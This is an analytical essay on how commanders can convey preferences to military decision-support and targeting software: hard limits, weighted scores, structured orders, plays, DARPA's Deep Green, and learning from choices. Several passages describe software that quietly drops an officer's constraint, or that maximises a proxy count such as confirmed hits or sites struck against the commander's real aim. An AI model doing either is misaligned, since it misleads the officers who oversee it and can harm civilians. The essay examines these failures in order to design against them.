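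To find out, McDermott and colleagues advise developers to interview at least three to five experienced people in each role, for about 90 minutes each, about anomalies they have met, times they had to improvise and cues a newcomer would miss. The developers then sort the notes by theme and adapt the general requirements to the system. A planning cell with an operations officer, a logistics officer and an intelligence officer would need at least nine interviews.

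### Three requirements for a planning aid

Suppose the system is the program that drafts options for resupplying a brigade. The illustrative numbers below show how specific a theme must become before an engineer can build it and a tester can check whether the system meets it.

**Observability.** McDermott and colleagues want the machine to show intermediate results that people can follow and to tell users what information it left out. A requirement for the planning aid could read: "For each plan, the aid shall list its data sources and the age of their data, mark any data older than six hours, and name any source it could not reach. An officer shall be able to open a travel time and see the road speeds, loading times and halts used to calculate it." To test this, developers could give officers ten plans, two of which depend on a bridge report from before a flood, and count how many officers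 find both within five minutes.

For directability, the guide calls for a set of constraints rich enough for people to describe what they need, and for a way to explore "what if" questions. A requirement for the aid might read: "An officer shall be able to close a road, fix a delivery time or reorder priorities within one minute, without a programmer. The aid shall return new plans within two minutes and highlight what changed. If no plan meets all the constraints, it shall name the ones that conflict." The last sentence matters most, because otherwise the program could drop one of the officer's constraints to find a solution without telling her.

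For **common ground**, the guide recommends that people and machines keep each other informed of goals and priorities. Applied to the aid, this becomes: "Before planning, the aid shall display the purpose, limits and priorities it is using, and an officer shall confirm or correct them. When an officer changes one, every screen shall show the change, and every plan made under the old version shall carry a warning." A tester could rank medical supplies above ammunition halfway through an exercise, then ask each officer which comes first and compare the answers with the aid's settings.

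Passing these tests would show that officers can find things and change them. Testing whether they then choose better plans requires a separate trial comparing officers with and without the aid.

The themes also conflict with each other. McDermott and colleagues want a machine to match its operator's expectations "under all circumstances", yet they also want it to recognise unexpected situations and change course. A planning aid that finds a better route nobody had thought of is useful, but it breaks the first requirement. Every extra alert helps with observability but adds to the interruptions that the guide tells designers to limit. Some requirements have no obvious test, such as the one that the machine shall understand its users' goals. A tester can check whether the aid displays the right priorities, but it could do that without understanding the goals.

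### Teammate or tool

Cognitive engineers disagree about what they are designing. In a 2004 paper, Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich set out ten challenges for making automation a "team player". They began with people, who must be reasonably predictable to each other, be open to redirection, and keep repairing their common ground as events change it when they work together. They argued that a machine that takes on part of the work has to meet similar demands, or its partners will spend their time guessing what it is doing.

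Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects the comparison. In his 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*, he argues that designers who aim for a teammate end up copying human traits and neglect what computers do far better than people, such as searching enormous records. He also says that calling a machine a teammate blurs who is responsible. He would rather give teams of people very powerful tools. In his view, more automation doesn't have to mean less human control. A digital camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically while the photographer keeps full control of the picture. If he is right, a single scale from human-only to fully autonomous, like the one in the UK's concept note, leaves out designs that combine high automation with high human control.

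Both sides would agree with much of the MITRE list. Klein and Shneiderman could both accept a planning aid that shows its sources, takes new constraints and stops when told to. McDermott and colleagues describe the machine as a partner throughout, but they also insist that people remain accountable and that the machine must not remove the operator from command.

The dispute has practical consequences for a smaller group of requirements, under which the machine must negotiate goals, criticise procedures, watch the operator for overload and judge when to interrupt. Say an officer's plan leaves one battalion without water from 04:00. A tool would show the shortage in red on the supply chart, which she might not look at. A machine teammate would raise it with her, but only if it judged that she wasn't too busy. If it judged wrongly, it might hold back the one warning she needed during an attack,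 when she is busiest. A sensible compromise is to let people fix in advance which warnings always get through, but this again relies on specification, because somebody has to foresee which warnings will be needed.

### What a ranking leaves out

Critics begin with decisions for which the officer couldn't write the list. According to an article in War on the Rocks, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether a strike could comply with international law, and a policy adviser consider whether the force should carry it out. In the article's example, intelligence has found an enemy commander, responsible for scores of coalition deaths, in a compound in a crowded district. The identification is firm and the expected civilian harm falls within the limits. But the compound is close to a site of great cultural importance, and the commander is talking to a faction that is exploring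 a ceasefire, through a back channel that took months to set up. He then prepares to leave, and nobody knows where he is going.

Software could estimate the blast damage and the chance of finding the target again, but to rank "strike" against "wait" it also needs a value for the negotiations. If nobody supplies one, the ranking leaves out the negotiations but still includes flying hours and munitions, which are easy to count. The staff could score "effect on negotiations" from −5 to +5. That is better than leaving it out, but a −3 from an adviser who has never met the negotiators would look as reliable on the screen as a measured distance.

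The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) in 2023. The commission's main report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), also warns that decision support brings "quantification logics" that risk reducing human beings, in this case the people under attack, to data points.

Scoring a system by what can be counted can distort its aims even when everyone knows what they want. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a system that learns to prefer low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. In a made-up example, a force can strike either ten trucks or two headquarters, and every strike will hit. Analysts can confirm 95% of hits on trucks but only 40% of hits on headquarters. If the software earns one point per confirmed hit, the trucks are worth 9.5 points and the headquarters 0.8.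 A commander who values one headquarters as much as 20 trucks would score the trucks at 10 and the headquarters at 40. The software would still recommend the trucks, and its many confirmed hits would make it look successful.

A designer can fix the truck problem by changing the score. The compound case is harder. Any decision there treats the talks as worth more than the man or less, just as a firing threshold of 0.90 commits a commander to a ratio of nine to one. The War on the Rocks article therefore goes a little too far when it says that no algorithm resolves the case because a person has to weigh values that have no common measure. But the decision-maker may have had no relative weights for the talks and the man until she faced this man, this shrine and this back channel. If so, her staff couldn't have entered the weights in the software beforehand, and weights from an earlier case would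 be wrong for this one.

### Eighty-six seconds

The critics' other argument is about time. In the war between the United States and Iran earlier in 2026, the Maven Smart System, a targeting program built by Palantir and running Anthropic's Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. War on the Rocks calculates from the widely cited figure of a thousand strikes in 24 hours that there were roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision, and argues that the existing review procedures were not made for that pace.

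The figure of 86 seconds per strike assumes that one team makes all the decisions, one after another. Spending ten minutes on each of a thousand strikes would take about 167 hours of work a day. That requires seven teams on duty at all times, or 21 teams working eight-hour shifts, which is a modest number for a force that can fly a thousand strikes a day. So the 86 seconds results from staffing as much as from software. Even with more teams, though, few officers would have the authority and the political knowledge to decide about the compound, and 21 teams working separately could each approve a reasonable strike without anyone noticing the strikes' combined effect.

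Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision support software structures the choice before a person reviews it. The software has already sorted the intelligence, dropped most candidates and ranked the rest, and a commander can't correct omissions she doesn't know about. GC REAIM adds that people hold on to early figures, a habit that psychologists call anchoring. If the first estimate of civilian deaths is two, later evidence pointing to ten may change their judgment less than it should. Repeated use of the software may also weaken people's ability to make such estimates unaided.

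The commission fears that people will become "mere rubber stampers", and it links this to responsibility. To answer for a decision, a person needs to know the relevant facts, understand the moral considerations and be able to consider alternatives. She remains legally responsible whatever the machine recommended, so a hurried approval can leave her accountable for a decision she had no real chance to judge.

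The commission's evidence is weaker than its reasoning. It writes that AI-assisted targeting has repeatedly misclassified civilians and neglected precautions, but the source it cites is a survey of AI policies in 80 countries, which does not compare strikes planned with and without AI. The commission also finds little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces harm to civilians. Both sides are therefore arguing about effects that nobody seems to have measured well.

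### The Red Cross position and the gap in policy

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) names military decision-making as one of three uses of AI that pose significant risks, along with autonomous weapons and information and communication technologies. It is concerned about recommendations on whom to detain as well as whom to attack. It holds that software should support human decisions without replacing them, and a 2024 article on its law and policy blog has nearly the same wording in its title.

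The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, makes 16 preliminary recommendations for developing and using decision support responsibly, according to the ICRC's event announcement *AI in Military Decision Making*. These recommendations imply that armies may use such systems. The committee takes a stricter position on weapons. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that in August the committee's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, joined the UN Secretary-General in calling for a legally binding agreement on autonomous and AI-guided weapons, and that the two described humanity as "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

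Several critics think this attention to weapons has led people to neglect decision support. In a submission to the UN, Jessica Dorsey, Marta Bo, Ingvild Bode and Elke Schwarz write that a decade of debate on AI in warfare has centred largely on autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make a similar complaint about the United States, where Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that recommends targets. They argue that such software has had little scrutiny because people wrongly presume that it preserves human judgement.

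They propose extending the directive to cover decision support. For every engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, one named person in the chain of command would be accountable. Operators would carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage of targeting, and systems would keep readable logs of their reasoning. Lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare", the legal category that triggers the review of a new weapon.

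The gap is narrower than it may sound, because commanders who use such software must still obey the law of war. The duties that Rosen and Anderson-Samways miss apply before an attack. Their proposed review of every target at every stage would also take a lot of time, so it would work only if commanders accepted fewer strikes or found many more reviewers.

The Global Commission partly agrees with both sides. Adam Hepworth and Zena Assaad, who want commanders to direct machines by intent, sat on its expert advisory group. It shares the critics' diagnosis, and it ranks command systems and intelligence among the uses most in need of governance. Yet most of its remedies concern design. It wants developers to build in legal and ethical requirements from the start, and to fix flaws early instead of passing them to users who may be unable to correct them. It seeks a legally binding commitment to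 human control only for decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### What each side answers

Designers point out that critics compare machines with an idealised officer. People also misidentify targets, anchor on first impressions and get tired when they work without software. In 2021 an American strike in Kabul hit the wrong target, and investigators had to reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. Good records would have left them less to reconstruct. GC REAIM recommends audit trails that log system outputs, the model's configuration, software changes and the points at which people intervened.

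Such a log could expose the rubber-stamping that critics fear. If a reviewer approved 40 targets in a row, spent 20 seconds on each and never opened the underlying imagery, the log would show this even if she didn't remember it. A log of the machine's own reasoning is less certain to help, because a fluent explanation may not describe what produced the recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore ask for reasoning traces that are faithful as well as readable.

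Software could also help with the review. The War on the Rocks article, despite its concerns about speed, treats the critics' objections as design requirements. It suggests systems that find precedents and flag allies' sensitivities, and a second AI that argues against each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. In the compound example, the second AI might at least prompt reviewers to check whether anyone had consulted the people running the back channel.

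Critics reply that someone still needs time to read all this. If a commander has 86 seconds and the second AI's objections take a minute to read, she has 26 seconds left for everything else, including deciding which AI to believe. Even according to the article, questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. Designers can respond that pace is also a setting, and that a program could release proposals only as fast as reviewers can examine them. However, they can't stop a commander under pressure from turning that limit off.

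Records have a similar limitation. A log can show who approved a strike and what was on her screen, but it doesn't give her the understanding or the freedom to refuse that would make the decision hers. An army could even use a perfect log to blame the last person who used a badly designed system. To prevent that, the log would also have to cover the people who chose the data, the weights and the pace, as the commission recommends. Some critics would still object, and no experiment could answer them, because they hold that a machine deciding who dies offends human dignity however few mistakes it makes.

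### The questions of fact

Much of the rest depends on evidence, and so does the choice between fresh human judgement in each case and command by stated intent.

| Question | If the answer is mostly yes | If it is mostly no |
|---|---|---|
| Can people specify their preferences before a case arises? | Hepworth and colleagues can let machines act within stated limits | Goldfarb and Lindsay are right to want a person in each case, and critics are right about what rankings omit |
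| Can people understand the output in the time they have? | Designers can cure many failures with better displays | A person who approves the output adds little |
| Can people and machines share a picture of the situation? | A machine can sensibly act as a teammate, even out of contact | It is safer as a tool with narrow limits |
| Does human review catch the machine's errors? | Review is worth some delay | Approval is a formality |
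| Does training improve any of this? | Armies can prepare junior leaders for the work Goldfarb and Lindsay describe | The burden falls on design, or on limits to use |

The answers will vary with the task. Officers may be able to specify everything that matters about a fuel delivery but very little of what matters about the compound. They may understand a map at a glance but not a ranking of 50 targets.

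Evidence that review rarely catches errors could support either side. Hepworth and colleagues could take it as a reason to stop pretending to supervise each action and to work on setting better limits beforehand. Critics could take it as a reason to slow down, or to keep the software away from targeting. To choose between them, we would also need to know how well people can write those limits.

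## Can preferences be written as rules, weights and formal orders?

How well people can write limits for a machine depends partly on the form they use. A commander can give software a limit it must not cross, a set of weights for comparing plans, an order broken into fields, or a named routine to run. Another officer can read exactly what the machine received in any of these forms and object to it, which is much harder when software infers preferences from past choices or from prose. The drawback is that the machine receives nothing the staff forgot to write down.

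### Limits that a program can check

A hard limit is a yes-or-no test that software applies to every proposed action. The staff supplies a no-strike list (hospitals, schools, dams and other protected places, with their coordinates), the boundary of the area where the force may act, the hours when it may act, and whatever parts of the rules of engagement can be expressed as data. When someone proposes a strike, the program measures the distance from the aim point to every listed place, checks that the strike is within the permitted area and hours, and rejects it if any test fails. This takes a fraction of a second, and the program applies the tests the same way every time.

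Writing preferences as rules works best when every term in the rule corresponds to something the machine can observe. *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), quotes an example from the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform loses its radio link, it must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator hasn't already selected. To obey this rule, a program needs to check only whether the link is working and whether the target is on the operator's list. The directive also calls for minimising unintended engagements, which an engineer can understand, but that instruction doesn't specify anything a program could check before firing.

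Some rules of engagement are easy to encode and others are hard, with many in between. "Don't fire into the civil corridor" can be written as a set of coordinates. "Fire only on aircraft that show hostile intent" requires someone to define hostile intent, perhaps as a fast descent towards the port with no answer to radio calls. An airliner with an electrical fire could meet that definition, and the software would treat it as hostile. When the staff replace "hostile intent" with three thresholds, they lose part of the rule's meaning, and the software can't recover it however exactly it applies them.

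Limits also go out of date, as the port's cost ratio did. If a hospital moves its patients to a school across town, a program using the old list of protected sites may wrongly report that there are none within 500 metres. An enemy can exploit limits too. For example, a ban on firing into the civil corridor gives a bomber a safe way in. Commanders may still want the ban, but they should know what they give up by keeping it. They can't see this if a program silently discards every plan that breaks a limit. The program would be more useful if it also showed the best plan it had rejected and the limit that plan broke.

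### Weights for comparing plans

Limits rule out some plans but don't rank the rest. Dominguez, McDermott and Brown (2020), in *Human Machine Teaming Elements of AI-enabled Course of Action Wargaming*, describe the Army's analysis of courses of action as manual, largely subjective and done with too little time. They were working on an Army project to build an AI recommender for this analysis. According to C4ISRNET's *Army AI helper would suggest actions in multidomain fights*, soldiers would set the tool's objectives and priorities, and it would suggest the best action.

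The simplest way to give a program priorities is to score each plan on several criteria, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results. In this illustrative comparison, two plans for reaching a besieged town have scores from 0 to 10, where higher is better, and each set of weights sums to 1.

| | Speed | Own losses avoided | Civilian harm avoided | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
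|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 6 | 4 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Plan B | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

Under the first set of weights, plan A's total is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.1. Plan A wins under these weights and plan B wins under the second set, although the plans themselves are the same. Both plans score 6 on own losses, so that criterion can't affect the choice. Plan A is four points better on speed and four points worse on civilian harm, so it wins whenever speed has more weight than civilian harm.

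A weight means little until someone says what a point is worth. Suppose a point of speed is one hour and a point of civilian harm is four expected deaths, with a score of 10 meaning no deaths. Plan A then arrives four hours sooner than plan B but is expected to kill 24 civilians instead of 8, which is 16 more deaths, or four for each hour saved. An hour is worth 2.5 points of civilian harm (ten deaths) under the first weights and 0.75 points (three deaths) under the second. A commander who accepted weights of 0.5 for speed and 0.2 for civilian harm as reasonable might well say no if an officer asked whether she would accept ten deaths to arrive an hour earlier.

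The choice of scale can reverse the result. Suppose another staff officer makes each point of civilian harm stand for eight deaths. Plan A now scores 7 on that criterion and plan B scores 9. With the second set of weights, plan A gets 7.3 and plan B gets 6.9, so plan A wins, although the plans, the expected deaths and the weights have not changed. Staffs should agree on the scale before they argue about the weights, and software should display the exchange rate between hours and lives.

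A less obvious flaw of weighted totals is that they can rule out a reasonable compromise. Suppose plan C scores 6.5 on speed, 6 on own losses and 5.5 on civilian harm (on the original scale). A commander who dislikes extremes might reasonably choose it, since it's tolerable on everything. But no set of positive weights will rank it first. An even mix of plans A and B would score 7 on speed and 6 on civilian harm, which is better than plan C on both, so at least one of those two plans must always have a higher total than plan C. If she gave the software two minimums, 6 for speed and 5 for civilian harm, plan C would be the only one left.

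Dominguez and her colleagues also interviewed six experts, all instructors at Army leadership schools, about what would help them most. The needs they identified were mainly for prediction. Planners wanted to see how the enemy might react over time and how likely each enemy plan was, so they could decide how long to spend preparing for it. This may partly reflect the questions, which were about wargaming, but it suggests that planners feel a greater need for reliable inputs to a scoring formula than for the formula itself.

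### When to use a weight and when to use a limit

A minimum score of 5 on civilian harm excludes plan A whatever the weights. On the original scale, that minimum allows at most 20 expected deaths, and plan A has 24. If the staff changes the scale to eight deaths per point, plan A scores 7 and passes, so it is safer to write the limit as "no more than 20 expected deaths" than as a score.

A single weight suits a preference that the commander would trade against others at a roughly steady rate. An officer can check this by asking how many hours she would give up to spare one more civilian, first when the plan is expected to kill 2 civilians and then when it is expected to kill 40. If her answers are similar, one weight is enough. If she would give up far more time at 40, the staff needs a weight that rises with the expected deaths, or a limit on them.

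A limit suits cases where no gain would change a commander's mind, or where a higher headquarters or the law has already settled the trade-off. The law of war's ban on attacking civilians as such is absolute, but its proportionality rule doesn't fit a fixed limit. That rule forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, so the acceptable harm depends on the target. A ceiling of 20 civilian deaths would allow a strike expected to kill 15 civilians to destroy one truck. The ceiling can serve as an extra precaution, but staying under it doesn't make a strike lawful.

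Limits also treat nearly identical plans very differently. With a limit of 20 expected deaths, the software accepts a plan with 20 and rejects one with 21, even if either estimate could easily be wrong by ten. For preferences that are strong but not absolute, the software could send any plan that exceeds the limit to a named officer who has the authority to allow it. That works if such plans are rare, but an officer who receives 50 a day will be as short of time as any other reviewer.

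### Orders broken into fields

Limits and weights describe what makes an action acceptable, but a machine also needs instructions about what to do. Around 2000, American researchers began developing Battle Management Language, a structured format for military orders. They wanted a headquarters to send orders to simulated units during an exercise without people retyping them into the simulator. The language's successor is C2SIM, a standard that the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization published in 2020. It covers the initial situation, orders and reports, and can carry orders to robots as well as simulations.

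Suppose a battalion commander gives this order: "B Company will screen the north bank from 06:00 to 14:00 so that the engineers can finish the bridge. Don't get drawn into a fight you can't break off." Screening means watching an area and giving early warning. The fields below are a simplified version of the real format.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | SCREEN-7 |
| Who orders it | 2nd Battalion |
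| Who does it | B Company |
| What | Screen |
| Where | Line OAK (four map coordinates) |
| Start and end | 12 May, 06:00 to 14:00 |
| Why | Enables task BRIDGE-1 |
| No field | "Don't get drawn into a fight you can't break off" |

A program can use an order in this form to move a simulated company to the right place, or to notice that another order sends the same company elsewhere at 10:00. The "why" field is especially useful. If the engineers abandon the bridge, the program can warn that SCREEN-7 no longer serves a purpose, which a tired staff might overlook.

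But the link to BRIDGE-1 doesn't show how much the bridge matters. A captain who has heard his commander talk mostly about the bridge for two days knows that he should accept some losses to protect it. The warning about fights is missing. The staff could add a rule that B Company withdraws if it meets more than two enemy platoons, and the software would follow it, but a captain who understood the purpose of the warning might also withdraw from a single platoon that was about to cut his only road out.

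Well-trained people are good at filling such gaps and computers are not, as the computer scientist Paul Cohen argued in his 1999 talk *Deep Understanding of Courses of Action*. Hepworth and colleagues list four functions of mission command: establishing intent, settling roles and responsibilities, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. Fields in a formal order handle roles and constraints well, and status reports help with monitoring, but much of the intent remains in the commander's prose.

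A richer language could express more of what people want. Adventium Labs' *lime Deep Green Seedling* (2007) proposed a language for plans that are made with limited information, contain actions with several possible outcomes, and include alternatives for those outcomes. The language also had to represent resources. An officer could use such a language to specify what B Company should do if the enemy arrived early, but she would have to think of that possibility and have time to write it down.

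### Plays

An operator can avoid much of this writing by choosing from routines prepared earlier. The human-automation researchers Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman called these routines "plays", as in American football, where a whole team acts on one short call. Barnes and colleagues, citing Miller and Parasuraman's 2007 paper, define plays as predetermined software solutions that an operator calls during a mission to deal with an immediate tactical problem.

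In a hypothetical play called "watch the bridge", two drones might take turns circling at 400 metres, swapping when the active drone's battery falls to 30%, and both would return home if the link failed for ten minutes. The operator calls the play, marks the bridge on a map and perhaps raises the altitude because of ground fire. The software works out the flight paths and handovers.

A play divides judgement between the person who writes it, who decides in advance how to do something, and the operator, who decides when to use it. Goldfarb and Lindsay could welcome the operator's choice, and Hepworth and colleagues could welcome the freedom the machine has once she has made it. Barnes and colleagues contrast plays with adaptive systems, in which software takes over when a trigger occurs, such as the operator becoming overloaded. The operator agrees before the mission when the software's decisions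 take precedence. In their missile defence example, she can override the automation until a time limit passes, after which the defences act by themselves.

Default settings are the weak point of a play. An operator who calls "watch the bridge" twenty times may forget that someone set the lost-link time to ten minutes, which suited an area without jamming. Two plays can also conflict, for example by sending the same drone to different places. A playbook has to stay small enough to remember. A crew can learn 12 plays, but 300 plays with six settings each would be almost as hard to use as a formal language.

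### Deep Green: from a sketch to a plan and its futures

Officers have long expressed plans by drawing on a map while they talk. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, tried to make software understand this in a programme called Deep Green. It asked for proposals in 2007 and wanted a system that would work in both directions, taking in a brigade commander's plan and showing what might follow from it. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*, which quotes the solicitation at length, describes three main parts:

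- Commander's Associate would convert the commander's sketch and speech into a course of action, and later show her the decisions ahead.
- Blitzkrieg would take the options for every side and rapidly simulate many different outcomes.
- Crystal Ball would compare those outcomes with reports from the real operation, update how likely each one was, drop the improbable ones, and prompt the commander to prepare options for the rest.

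The number of futures grows very quickly. If each side has three options and each pairing can end in three ways, one round produces 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 futures. A second round with the same choices produces 729, and a third 19,683. No staff could keep track of these, so the software had to select which ones to show. If the combat model was wrong, the software might discard the future that was about to happen. Crystal Ball would give each future a likelihood, a value and a flexibility score. The likelihood is a prediction, but the value depends on what the commander wants, and the drawing would have to supply that somehow.

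DARPA expected officers to want to draw their own options. "Leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action," it wrote in the solicitation, although it still funded modest experiments with software that varied human plans. Colonel John Surdu, who ran the programme, said in AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead* that a pilot had shown that software could recognise sketches, but that getting it to interpret a collection of symbols as a plan remained a major hurdle.

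The programme produced working software. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) lists sketching and speech tools, fast models for generating possible futures, and an interface for exploring the later effects of a decision. According to the 2011 exhibit, the developers then combined the main parts into a prototype and evaluated it with military operators in simulations, but neither document gives the results.

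An outside evaluator tested the programme's sketch recognisers on 172 symbols in 2008, and the best one ranked the correct symbol first 73% of the time. When users also spoke the symbol's name, the combined system reached 96%. Hammond, Logsdon and colleagues separately built software to recognise 485 hand-drawn symbols and tested it on 5,900 drawings (*A Sketch Recognition System for Recognizing Free-Hand Course of Action Diagrams*).

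DARPA gave the software company Adapx a $1.8 million contract for the last phase, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA draws upon Adapx for C2 solution*. Army Technology reports that Deep Green would use the resulting symbols to fill out operation orders. In a controlled 2013 trial, 12 soldiers experienced with the Army's existing command software entered a plan using both that software and the new speech-and-drawing system, after 30 minutes of training on the new one. They placed symbols 235% faster with the new system.

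That is a large gain for such a short training session, but the soldiers were copying a plan they had been given. The trial measured how quickly they could enter symbols, so it couldn't show whether the software could infer why anyone would want the plan. The software did guess tasks from the symbols. If a user placed a supply unit near a supply route, it suggested "resupply along the route", which the user could accept or correct. This is useful, but far easier than inferring what the commander would give up to complete the task.

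In February 2012 DARPA nevertheless claimed, in its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012), that Deep Green automatically inferred the commander's intent and had "radically reduced" the time needed to plan and execute operations. The document gives no measurements to support these claims. It lists Deep Green as a completed programme and states that its technologies had gone to the Army.

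The budgets suggest that Deep Green finished earlier than DARPA had planned. For fiscal year 2011, the agency first planned to spend $17.7 million, then $13.7 million, and finally reported $5.6 million. It also dropped the $4.2 million it had planned for 2012. The 2011 document included plans for live field exercises, followed by exercises against "a live, intelligent enemy", but the 2012 document lists only virtual ones. DARPA didn't report a technical failure, and programmes like this are supposed to close after handing over their results. Still, Deep Green seems to have ended before anyone tested it against a thinking opponent, which was the most important test for a system meant to prevent surprise. The sketching software stayed in use in Army and Marine Corps organisations, which adopted it for experiments and exercise planning, but there is much less public record of what happened to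 the forecasting half.

### How a measure replaces the aim

Deep Green's targets also illustrate a problem with turning any preference into a number. The system was to analyse three options for each side and present the results in under 30 minutes in the first phase, and in three minutes by the end of the third. Speed is easy to measure, but a staff wants it in order to make better decisions. Surdu also proposed measuring whether the system's warnings came early enough to make a staff more effective with it than without it, which is much closer to that aim. The budget documents claim success on speed but do not include this comparison.

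Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure that tracked an aim well enough tends to stop tracking it once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. American commanders in Vietnam counted enemy dead as a sign of progress, and units under pressure for high numbers had reason to exaggerate and to count dead civilians as fighters.

Software can cause the same failure without any dishonesty, even when its measure was reasonable at first, unlike the confirmed hits that favoured trucks over headquarters. Suppose the port commander wants to reduce the number of missiles that reach the port. The enemy has 10 well-hidden working launch sites and 40 decoys that are easy to find. Aircrews who choose targets by their own judgement strike 10 sites in a week, 6 of them working, and the attacks decline. The staff notices that fewer missiles follow weeks with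 more strikes, and tells the software to maximise the number of sites struck. It picks 30 sites that are easy to reach, three times as many as the aircrews struck, but only 3 are working, so half as many launchers are destroyed.

The staff's data correctly showed that strikes went together with fewer missiles, but this was because the crews had been choosing sites that mattered. The new instruction removed that choice. A stronger program makes the problem worse because it searches more thoroughly for targets that raise the count. The enemy may then build more decoys, since each one now draws a bomb.

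Stand-in measures can also be hidden inside the criteria for comparing plans. A program might estimate "civilian harm avoided" from blast size and the number of people in nearby buildings. That estimate would miss people who fell ill a month later because the strike cut off their water. A commander could therefore give civilian harm a very high weight and still not get the protection she wanted for civilians.

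She could tell the software to minimise missile arrivals directly, but those also depend on the weather and the enemy's stocks, and a trend may take weeks to appear. It is more practical to keep the count and check it against something the software doesn't optimise, which analysts could do by examining a random sample of struck sites each week. In the example, the share of working launchers would fall from 60% to 10% while the count rose, and the staff would know to change the instruction. Armies like counts partly because they save this sort of work, so busy analysts could easily drop the check.

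### Which preferences survive, and how to find out

Boundaries, times and links between tasks probably keep their meaning best when encoded, as long as someone keeps the boundaries and times current. Weights capture priorities reasonably well when the criteria have natural units and the new plans resemble those the commander had in mind. Plays capture routine methods in familiar conditions. None of these encodings captures well how much the commander thinks a purpose is worth, or which of her own orders she would want a subordinate to break for it. Barnes and colleagues warn that a machine's model of the world may differ from its operator's, so that it misreads the intent of her commands. Filling in a form correctly doesn't remove that risk.

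Researchers could measure fairly cheaply what is lost when an order is encoded by having people stand in for the machine. A commander writes an order in prose, and her staff encodes it as limits, weights and fields. One group of officers reads only the prose, and another reads only the encoded version. Both groups answer 100 questions about events the order doesn't cover, such as whether B Company should stay if the bridge collapses but the engineers are still on the bank. The commander answers the same questions without seeing the officers' answers, then answers them again a month later.

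Suppose she agrees with her own earlier answers 92 times out of 100, the prose group agrees with her 85 times, and the group with the encoded order agrees with her 70 times. Of the encoded group's 30 disagreements with her, 15 would then be due to the encoding, 7 to the prose and 8 to her own inconsistency. The researchers should also look at which answers went wrong, because five errors about when to abandon wounded soldiers would be unacceptable even if fifteen about reporting times were tolerable.

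The experiment could include software that reads the commander's prose directly. Breaking Defense (2026) describes a US Air Force experiment in which people and AI tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missile data. If the software matched the commander's answers better than officers with the encoded order did, fields and weights would not be the best way to convey her preferences. She might still want her firmest limits in a form that a simple program can enforce and a lawyer can read.

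## Can machines learn preferences from examples and plain language?

Software can also infer what a commander wants from the choices she makes, or read the same prose she gives her officers. With either method, she doesn't have to assign a numerical value to an hour or a life, and the software might learn priorities that don't fit any field in a formal order. But its mistakes are harder to spot than a wrong weight.

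### Learning a score from choices

Suppose a commander looks at two plans for reaching the besieged town, A and B, and picks the one she prefers. She does the same for many other pairs. The usual way to learn from such choices, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, gives each plan a score, *r*, and assumes that her choice depends on the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

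The probability is one half if the scores are equal and approaches one as A's lead grows. A program fits the model by adjusting the scores to make the choices she made as likely as possible.

If she compares A and B on four different days and prefers B three times, the best fit gives B a probability of 3/4. The formula produces 3/4 when exp(−(r_B − r_A)) = 1/3, so the gap r_B − r_A is ln 3, or about 1.1. Only the gap matters, so scores of 0 and 1.1 mean the same as scores of 10 and 11.1. Four choices are very little evidence, because a commander with no preference would pick B at least three times with a probability of 5/16, or 31%.

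A score for plan A is no help with plan C, which nobody has compared with anything. Developers therefore calculate the score from a plan's features, usually with a neural network. A much simpler version uses two features:

r = −a × hours − b × civilian deaths

If she takes the faster plan in three out of four pairs that differ only by one hour, *a* is 1.1. If she chooses each plan equally often when one is four hours faster and the other kills two fewer civilians, then 4*a* = 2*b*, so *b* is 2.2. The software has then found that she would accept a two-hour delay to spare one civilian. Learning this trade-off from her choices is an advantage over using written weights, which can commit a commander, without her noticing, to accepting ten deaths to save an hour.

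Comparisons are one of several ways to teach a machine while it works. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, set out a US Army research agenda that also includes instructions, demonstrations, corrections and ratings. They want officers to choose among these methods as the situation requires, for example by correcting one route on a map or banning a risky action. When they wrote, researchers still had to work out how to combine the methods in a single system and how to infer people's aims in a task as long as planning an operation.

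### What choices leave out

The plans compared above differed by at most two deaths. The original plan A reaches the town four hours sooner than plan B but is expected to kill 16 more civilians. With the fitted values, the formula gives a chance of less than one in a trillion that she would choose A. She probably would choose B, but no commander is that predictable. The figure comes from extending a straight line far past the choices it was fitted to, and she might judge the plans differently if the town were about to fall.

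The model also has no information about her reasons. Say she rejects the river road in ten comparisons because it passes a refugee camp, but the data describe roads only by length and width. The river road is narrow, so the software learns that she dislikes narrow roads. It then sends a convoy down a wide road past another camp, and its accuracy in predicting her past choices doesn't reveal the error.

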